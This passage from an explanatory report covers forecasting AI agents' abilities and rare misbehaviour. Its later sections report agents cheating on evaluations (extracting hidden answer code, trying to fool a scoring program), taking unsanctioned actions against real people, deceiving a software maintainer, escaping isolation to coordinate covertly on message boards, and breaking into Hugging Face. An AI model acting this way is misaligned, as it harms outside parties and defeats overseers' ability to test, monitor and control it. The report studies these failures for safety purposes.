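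Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, because an agent has to combine many skills and a limited set of examples may not teach them all. The metric argument probably applies more strongly to agents than to the tests its proponents developed it for, because agents' tasks have many steps and benchmarks usually score only the final result. We should therefore expect agents' scores to rise suddenly even when the underlying models improve gradually. To test this directly, researchers could run increasingly large models in the same scaffold on long tasks, and record both how many steps each model completed correctly and whether it succeeded. The scaffold has to stay the same because changing it can produce a jump in scores by itself, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 games.

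## How well do trends and other test scores predict the next agents?

On an existing benchmark, past scores can predict the best future agent's score fairly well. One forecast made about a year ahead missed by 6 percentage points. Forecasts of the length of tasks agents will be able to complete are much less certain, and neither kind of forecast helps much in predicting performance on work that differs from the tests.

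Users of conventional software rarely need to forecast what the next version will do, because its developers decide that and can announce it. People outside an AI company can't use the scaling laws that its developers fit to their own small models, so they have to forecast agents' abilities from public information, mainly release dates and test scores.

### From a release date to a benchmark score

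Pimpale and colleagues tried to forecast the score of the best agent at a given date. They first collected the models that scored higher than every earlier one and fitted a straight line to their general ability over time:

ability = c × date + d.

They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts ability into a benchmark score:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × ability + f))).

The constants *c*, *d*, *e* and *f* come from past models. The second step uses all models, not only the best, on the assumption that ability and score are related in the same way for weak and strong models.

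Suppose the best model's ability is 1,300 points now and rises by 100 points a year, and the S-curve gives a score of 50% at 1,300. If *e* is 0.01, the forecast score is 73% after one year and 88% after two. The same gain in ability adds 23 percentage points to the score in the first year but only 15 in the second, because the S-curve flattens as it nears 100%.

The researchers tried two measures of general ability. One was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons. The other measure, PC-1, is a weighted combination of a model's scores on several benchmarks.

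To test the method, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted the curves to the oldest group and predicted the next one, then added that group to the data and predicted the one after it. For the best models, the root-mean-square error was 8.2 percentage points when they predicted PC-1 from the release date and then the benchmark score from PC-1. It was 9.5 points when they used Elo instead of PC-1, and 12.5 points when they predicted the score directly from the date. When they used training computation instead of the date, the error was 10.5 points with PC-1 and 19.7 with Elo.

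These tests used six question-and-answer benchmarks rather than agent tasks, and some covered only two months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

### How the January 2026 forecasts turned out

Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Simple scaffold | Best scaffolds |
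|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | Machine learning research, where 1 equals the human experts' result | 0.73 | No forecast |

The best model had scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified when OpenAI published its audit of the benchmark in early 2026. Companies choose scaffolds that suit their models, so the relevant forecast is 87%, which was 6 points too high. Comparing the score with the 54% forecast would wrongly make the prediction look 27 points too low. The trend was clearly useful, because a forecast of no progress beyond the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent's 62.2% would have been 19 points too low.

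Flawed tasks in the benchmark may account for part of the 6-point error. The S-curve levels off at 100%, but if about 16% of the tasks are flawed, as the audit suggests, an agent that solved all the others would score only about 84% unless it also passed some flawed ones.

The forecast of 54% with a simple scaffold was probably too low. Devstral 2, a December 2025 model well below the best, averaged 63.5% in the repeated runs by Bjarnason and colleagues, although with a different scaffold. The tiny mini-SWE-agent also reportedly does about as well as much larger systems, whereas Pimpale and colleagues expected a gap of 33 points between simple and elaborate scaffolds. Newer models may depend less on the scaffold because their developers now train them to work as agents.

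How accurate forecasts for RE-Bench look depends heavily on the month in which one checks them. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) compared two Anthropic models on four of the benchmark's tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model in January, passed 25% of its attempts on average. Opus 4.6, released in February, passed about 96%. These are pass rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the forecast of 0.73. But Pimpale and colleagues also expected agents to equal the experts around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

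Checking the Cybench forecasts fairly also requires results from the same conditions the forecasts assumed. A pass@10 result, for example, can't show whether a forecast for single attempts was right.

### METR's time horizon

Because benchmarks saturate, Kwa and colleagues at the nonprofit METR proposed a measure without an upper limit, the 50% time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that the agent completes with a 50% success rate.

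METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years of experience to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours. The agent usually finishes much faster than that. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that these professionals know less about the task than someone doing similar work in their own job, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new employee than for an experienced one.

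METR then runs the agent several times on each task and fits a logistic curve:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log h − log t))).

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the one from item response theory, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. It also gives the length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time:

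80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, *h* is about 12 hours and β is about 0.6. The curve gives an 80% chance of success on tasks of about 70 minutes and a 37% chance on tasks of 30 hours. The chance of success falls so slowly as tasks get longer that the 50% horizon alone can be misleading. A buyer who knows only the 12-hour figure might give the agent a day's work without realizing that it would fail about one in five 70-minute tasks.

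An agent with a two-hour horizon may always complete some two-hour tasks and always fail others, rather than having an even chance at each. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours. It always failed another third, and its results varied on the rest.

### How fast the horizon grows

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its measurements in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR reported how many days the best models' 50% horizon took to double.

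| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day doubling time for the new tasks relies on old results for the three earliest models. Changing the test tasks can change a forecast even when the models stay the same. The new tasks shortened the other doubling times partly because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

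The choice of period matters even more. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on the new tasks. If the best model's horizon doubles every 196 days, it will be about 19 hours a year later. The forecast is 37 hours if the doubling time is 131 days, and 92 hours if it is 89 days. All three exponential trends fit the past well, but the longest forecast is almost five times the shortest.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep curves had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon for strong models and tended to lower it for weak ones. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and generally raised the 80% horizons. The doubling times in the table predate the correction, so they are probably a little too short.

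### Too few long tasks

The best agents now succeed at most of METR's tasks, so their horizons depend on a few long ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has measured human times for only five of these. The other times are estimates, and METR's analysis suggests that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours.

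This makes the results sensitive to details. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 when METR leaves out the public tasks, mostly because that removes the model's successes on RE-Bench. Counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a pass also lowers the horizon, from 12 hours to 9, even though it improves the model's results. This happens because a few failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

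GPT-5.6 Sol showed another problem. METR (2026) found in June that it cheated more often than any other public model tested in the same scaffold. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
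| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives finding an answer key the same credit as days of skilled work. A trend line needs one point per model, and here that point depends on how cheating is scored.

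METR has since changed what it tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks related to AI research, including a competition to train a small language model quickly. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from a new set of tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new set includes much longer tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

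### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

METR's two horizons have to be measured separately for each model. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a simpler model in 2025, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. Success then falls like the amount of a radioactive substance:

P(success) = 2^(−t / h).

If the 50% horizon *h* is two hours, the agent completes half of the two-hour tasks, a quarter of the four-hour tasks and an eighth of the six-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always 32% of the 50% horizon, because 2^(−0.32) is about 0.8. If this pattern held, one measurement would be enough to predict an agent's success at any length of task.

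| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the failure rate is constant | 80% horizon measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 minutes | 231 minutes | About 70 minutes |

The measured values are much lower than the model predicts. METR's curve-fitting mistake made the 80% horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 too short, but it can't explain the whole gap. The figures for Opus 4.6 date from after the correction and still differ by a factor of more than three.

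Errors in the task lengths explain some of this gap. If METR underestimates the length of a hard task, the agent seems to fail at a short task, which lowers the 80% horizon. METR's rough adjustment for such errors gives Opus 4.6 horizons of 458 minutes at 50% and 76 minutes at 80%. A constant failure rate would imply 147 minutes at 80%, so the gap shrinks to a factor of about two. METR stresses that this adjustment is very uncertain.

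The rest probably arises because tasks of the same length aren't equally hard for an agent. For example, an agent might have a 50% horizon of 20 hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each half. Its overall 50% horizon would be about 118 minutes. Ord's formula would then predict an 80% horizon of 38 minutes, but the true value would be 21 minutes, because the agent often fails even short tasks in the hard half. GPT-5 always solved a third of its tasks and always failed another third, which suggests a similar mix of easy and hard tasks.

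METR also tried a more flexible curve in which the failure rate can fall as a task goes on. It predicted results on tasks not used for fitting about as well as METR's own curve did. Ord's idea may therefore be useful if the failure rate is allowed to fall during a task, but a buyer who took a third of the published 50% horizon as a safe task length would overestimate these agents.

### One score for general ability

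Release dates are a rough guide because two models released on the same day can differ greatly. Once a model exists, its results on other tests are more informative. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted benchmark scores for all models, not just the best, their error was 14.6 percentage points using the release date, 10.2 using training computation, 8.0 using the Elo rating and 6.8 using PC-1, which they calculated from the other benchmarks.

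PC-1 comes from a 2024 study by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns that best captures the differences between models. This combination gives each model a single number, PC-1, which accounted for about 80% of the variation in scores. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, which is why we can predict a model's score on one test from tests of other abilities. The remaining 20% includes whatever a model is unusually good or bad at.

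Both ability measures have weaknesses. PC-1 stops rising when models reach the top score on all its benchmarks. Elo ratings have no ceiling, but they are meaningful only relative to the other models in the comparison. They are also based on people's preferences between chat answers, which measure an agent's skill only indirectly.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It places models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties on one scale, so a new, harder benchmark can extend the index when models saturate an old one. Forecasters can then fit a trend to many years of the index, but the rate of progress can still change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's progress on such an index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to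 2.8. Anyone who extended the earlier trend would have underestimated the company's newest models. Outsiders can't check this finding well, because it includes unreleased models and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report.

### Cheap questions that predict expensive tests

In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict agents' scores on four benchmarks without running any agents. They collected results for 14 models on 19 ordinary benchmarks, whose questions typically cost around a cent each to run, compared with $0.38 to $1.89 for a task on the agent benchmarks. For each agent benchmark, they chose the 100 ordinary questions whose results best tracked the models' scores on it and fitted a linear formula to those results.

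They then left out one model at a time, chose the questions again using the other 13, and predicted the missing model's scores. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, ranging from 2.1 on SWE-bench Verified to 5.8 on GAIA. When they predicted which of two models would do better, they were right 84% of the time. Predicting equally well by testing a random sample of the agents' tasks cost about 100 times as much.

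The result for SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than its small error suggests. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was only 0.61, so the models' scores must have been close together, and guessing the average would also have been fairly accurate. The test also ignored release order, so the researchers could use Claude Opus 4.6 to predict Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 to predict K2. Forecasting a new generation from older ones is harder, and Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model differs from those used for fitting.

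The questions that best predicted agents' scores often had little to do with the agents' work. Many of those chosen for SWE-bench Verified were visual puzzles, although its tasks contain only text. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already did well on simple coding questions, so these no longer separated strong models from weak ones. With only 14 models and thousands of candidate questions, some of the chosen questions may also have matched the scores by chance. A formula like this can estimate an agent's score but not explain what the agent will be able to do.

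Researchers have also tried to predict scores from a description of a test, without running it. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 descriptions of experiments from research papers and asked how well GPT-4 or GPT-4o had done. On papers from 2025, GPT-5 was off by an average of 14.8 points, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. Seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points on a small sample. GPT-5 was better at ranking different parts of the same benchmark by difficulty. Most of these tests didn't involve agents, but the errors suggest that even experts can't predict a score well before someone has run the test.

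### Forecasts that got the speed wrong

Some human forecasters correctly predicted the kind of progress but misjudged its speed. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The next month, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once.

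Cotra then wrote in Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, that her forecast had been much too conservative, and she now guessed more than 100 hours. She had started from the long-run doubling time and adjusted it only slightly for the faster recent trend. It is hard to say whether 24 hours was too low. GPT-5.6 Sol was still below 24 hours in June by METR's standard scoring, but it was at more than ten times that if cheating counts as success.

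The Forecasting Research Institute found a clearer case of underestimation. In 2022, it asked experts and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records on other questions) how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave an average chance of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal-level results in July 2025.

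Others expected progress to be faster than it was. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, predicted that agents would reach 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August. A commenter on a LessWrong post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the best score was only about 75%, up from about 64% in April, so it had risen about half as much as predicted. Another commenter read one of the scenario's curves as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. Opus 4.5's horizon was measured at 27 minutes. METR's old curve fitting made that figure too low, but the corrected figure was still far below four hours.

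On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median dates for general AI have also moved later at times. This shows that forecasters came to think their earlier dates were too soon, but nobody can grade a date until it passes or general AI arrives.

The same scenario can predict progress that is too fast on one measure and too slow on another. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers this several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. He notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up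 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Forecasts that got the kind of ability wrong

Forecasters can correct a trend's growth rate as new scores arrive, but it is harder for them to notice that the trend measures a different kind of ability from the one that matters. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 commentary, Naam argues that the time horizon has this problem. He compares METR's trend and the *AI 2027* scenario with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents in their own work. From June to October, the length of OpenAI's real research tasks that agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than either the trend or the scenario implied.

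Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark as right or wrong, whereas real research is messier. METR's own results fit this explanation. Its agents did worse on messier tasks, and their success dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Newsroom America reports that in the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

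These findings are consistent with the rapid rise on coding tasks. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so we would expect agents to improve faster on such tasks than on choosing a research direction. But it is a mistake to read a 12-hour horizon as the ability to do any 12 hours of office work, and a better estimate of the doubling time won't correct it.

Measured time horizons can also understate what agents can do. Cotra notes that agents with horizons of hours have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though those tasks had unusually precise specifications. She also suspects that the time horizon may lose its meaning for very long projects, because people can usually divide a year of software work into pieces that take a few weeks. If agents can do the same, an agent that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might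 manage much larger projects. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

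## Can rare and unintended actions be foreseen from tests?

Developers can forecast the rate of some known kinds of misbehaviour after release, often to within a factor of two. They are much worse at foreseeing behaviour that nobody has measured. Two incidents in July 2026 surprised the organisations running the tests.

### Too rare for a thousand tests

Suppose an agent deletes data without permission in one run out of 100,000. A developer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing this at least once. If customers then use the agent a million times, it will happen about ten times, and the chance that it never happens is about 1 in 22,000. By the rule of three, the developer would need 300,000 runs without such a deletion to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100,000.

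The average rate also doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. Every prompt might carry the same tiny risk, or one prompt in 100,000 might trigger the deletion every time. Most cases probably fall between these extremes, with some prompts much riskier than others.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

A test in which nothing goes wrong can still be informative, because some prompts come closer than others to causing the unwanted behaviour. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate, for each test prompt, the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to extrapolate how the maximum will grow with more prompts.

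To do this, they convert each probability into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with *p*. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

log(1/n) = aψ + b,

where 1/*n* is the share of prompts that score at least ψ. The constant *a* is negative because high scores are rarer. Solving for ψ gives the score to expect from the riskiest of *n* prompts, which they convert back into a probability:

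ψ(n) = −(log n + b) / a, and p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has at least a 1-in-100-million chance of causing the behaviour, and the riskiest has a 1-in-10,000 chance. The second probability is the square root of the first. If every tenfold increase in the number of prompts has this effect, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts will cause the behaviour 1% of the time, and the riskiest of 100,000 will cause it 10% of the time.

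Jones and colleagues tested the method on four Claude models, using prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

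In an experiment closer to what agents do, Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. When no test prompt had made the unwanted answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. But the model only had to pick an answer, and the researchers warn that it might behave differently on more open-ended prompts.

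The method would be expensive to use on agents. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one fixed text, which the network can compute in a single pass. An agent could delete a database through many series of commands, so a tester would have to run the agent many times to estimate the risk. At about $1 per run, 100 runs on each of 1,000 tasks would cost $100,000, and most tasks with a risk well below 1% per run would still show no deletions.

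The forecasts also depend on people using the model as the testers did. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and their "deployment" prompts from the same collection, so they didn't check what happens when attackers adapt or customers find new uses. They also didn't check forecasts for millions or billions of prompts, because it wasn't feasible to measure the true values.

### Forecasts compared with rates after release

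OpenAI makes its tests resemble real use by building them from real conversations. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply and had the new model write another. A third model counted the replies that showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers repeated the count on real conversations with the new model. Tests built this way are also harder for a model to recognise. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both the simulated and the real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the runs in traditional evaluations.

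The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

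The forecast was within a factor of two of the observed rate in 15 of the 20 categories. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have done nearly as well, coming within a factor of two in 13. By the researchers' statistical test, the forecasts were no better overall than this assumption. They were closer than it in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least half, but a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change.

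The simulation is more useful for predicting whether a problem will get better or worse. Across three releases, rates of forbidden content changed by at least half in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before, predicted it in 7.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues found that most of their large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, such as how the tools worked, rather than from changes in what users asked. Better engineering could remove much of this error. They finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts only after the model's release, but before anyone on the team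 had looked at the results. An earlier set, registered before the release, did no better against the assumption that rates would stay the same.

Developers also want warning of misbehaviour that isn't yet on their list. Calculator hacking was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that an automated search of the simulated replies would have found it before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one, fairly common behaviour. The researchers acknowledge that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

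People outside OpenAI can try to make the same forecasts with public data. Forecasts based on WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. OpenAI calculates that a behaviour with a true rate of about 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 such conversations.

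All of these rates come from single replies in a chat. Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change things outside the conversation, and running an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. For OpenAI's coding agent, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' output, with access to the original run and a copy of the code. A model that compared the simulated runs with real ones could then tell them apart no better than chance. This shows that the simulation is realistic, but not that it can forecast how often the next agent will misbehave.

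### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project by deceiving the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

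Under these conditions, the behaviour wasn't rare. Mythos 5 acted this way in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). At that rate, ten runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing it. This calculation assumes independent runs, but these weren't, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Still, AISI's difficulty was clearly not a need for hundreds of thousands of tests.

AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, but it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It expected agents to use the internet for downloads and did not anticipate that they would act against real people. It also hadn't told them not to, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed such an instruction. A general security alarm revealed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began.

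The 21% applies only to this exercise, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely Mythos 5 is to do this in other settings. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made it look as though the agents could only complete the exercise by going beyond its intended limits, which may have pushed them towards more extreme methods. But agents also did this in some runs where they had everything they needed.

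### What earlier tests had shown before the Hugging Face attack

In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report describe several earlier signs.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed or did |
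|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another in a shared store of software and reached the internet without permission | Late in the month, an internal team saw some of both |
| 27 June | Probed the internal network during a hacking test | Staff traced an alarm to the test and its improvised message board, but advised that it need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the software store, in which they had gained administrator access | The security team repaired it, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
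| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board and broke into Hugging Face | An alarm on 19 July led to an investigation, which found the link the next day |

OpenAI's tests had already shown agents escaping their restrictions and communicating without permission, and cheating on tests was also a well-known problem. But the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare and unexpected combination of events. That may be true of the combination, but most of the individual events had happened before.

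The test results also contained a clue that became clear only later. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. During the incident, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The scale of the cooperation was a surprise. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. The details are less certain than the overall picture because the investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable to read the logs.

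Cotra misjudged the attack even after she knew it had happened. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that she had expected to find a few agents stealing the answers to their tasks. But the agents already had a way to work out the answers, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Some risked failing their own task to help the others. Six months earlier, publicly known cheating had typically involved a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file.

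Testing agents one at a time would miss this kind of cooperation. Suppose that one agent in 10,000 starts a message board, and that half of the agents who find one join in. In a test of 1,000 isolated agents, probably none will start a board. If a developer then runs 20,000 agents that share a system, there is an 86% chance that at least one will start a board, and thousands may then join. In the real case, over 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message.

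How often a model takes unintended actions also depends heavily on the set-up. After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise computer systems during the same hacking test. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions. Testing only the ChatGPT set-up could therefore have led OpenAI to badly underestimate the danger inside its research systems, while results from the research set-up would greatly overstate the danger for ChatGPT users.

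### Repairing a program and retraining a model

The Hugging Face incident involved faults in ordinary software as well as unwanted behaviour by a model, and OpenAI dealt with the two differently. It reported the flaws in its software store to the program's maker, and together they reproduced them and checked that the patches worked. OpenAI could not patch the model in the same way. It stopped training and running the model and moved its parameters to restricted storage. It is now training later models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken.

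OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and it believes the communication came from training agents to work in teams. But this is much less precise than finding a faulty line of code. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would reliably address the cause.

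Retraining may also change behaviour unintentionally. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the rate of hateful content in Williams and colleagues' data fell from 38 to 18 per 100,000 replies, while sexual content rose from 53 to 89. This is weak evidence of side effects, since the models differ in many ways and rates often varied as much during one model's release as between models.

Once a programmer has an input that reliably triggers a fault in ordinary software, running the repaired program on that input shows whether the repair worked there. Checking a change to an agent's rare behaviour can take far more runs. If retraining is supposed to reduce an agent's rate of unauthorised deletions from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, confirming the new rate with 95% confidence would take about 3 million runs without an unauthorised deletion. Ordinary software can also be hard to repair. Some faults, like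 those behind flaky tests, are hard to reproduce, and fixing one flaw may leave others. OpenAI repaired its software store on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another flaw.

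## Are agents becoming more predictable and better understood?

Agents have become more predictable in some ways. Newer models' stated confidence is closer to their average success rate, and they break explicit rules less often. But their results vary only a little less when they repeat a task, and their confidence is often a poor guide to which answers are wrong. Developers are getting better at testing agents and restricting their actions, but researchers can't yet use models' internals to predict how agents will behave on new tasks.

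### Signs of improvement

If agents are becoming more predictable, an agent that repeats a task should get the same result more often, and its stated confidence should match its success rate more closely. Forecasts of how new models will perform should also have smaller errors. If people are coming to understand agents better, they should be able to use their explanations to correctly predict what agents will do in new cases.

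It is hard to say whether forecasts are improving, because researchers have used different methods on different benchmarks. The evidence about repeated runs and confidence is better.

### A study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented the broadest evidence at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents worked on 165 GAIA questions and the 26 verified airline tasks from tau-bench. Each agent attempted each task five times, at a temperature of 0 if the model allowed it.

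The researchers then repeated the tasks under changed conditions. They gave the agents five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed details such as date formats and data field names. After finishing a task, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to check the logs for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

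For each task, the researchers calculated outcome consistency from the agent's success rate *p*:

outcome consistency = (2p − 1)².

An agent that succeeds at a task half of the time (*p* = 0.5) scores 0, the lowest possible value. At *p* = 0.9 it scores 0.8², or 0.64, and it scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails. The agent's overall score is the average over all tasks.

*New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, described early results in which agents' outcome consistency ranged from 0.30 to 0.75. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which includes newer models, it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Much of that difference comes from a correction to the formula, so it isn't evidence that agents have improved. The formula in the first version of the study gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so an agent that solved a task four times out of five scored 0 instead of 0.36.

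### What improved and what didn't

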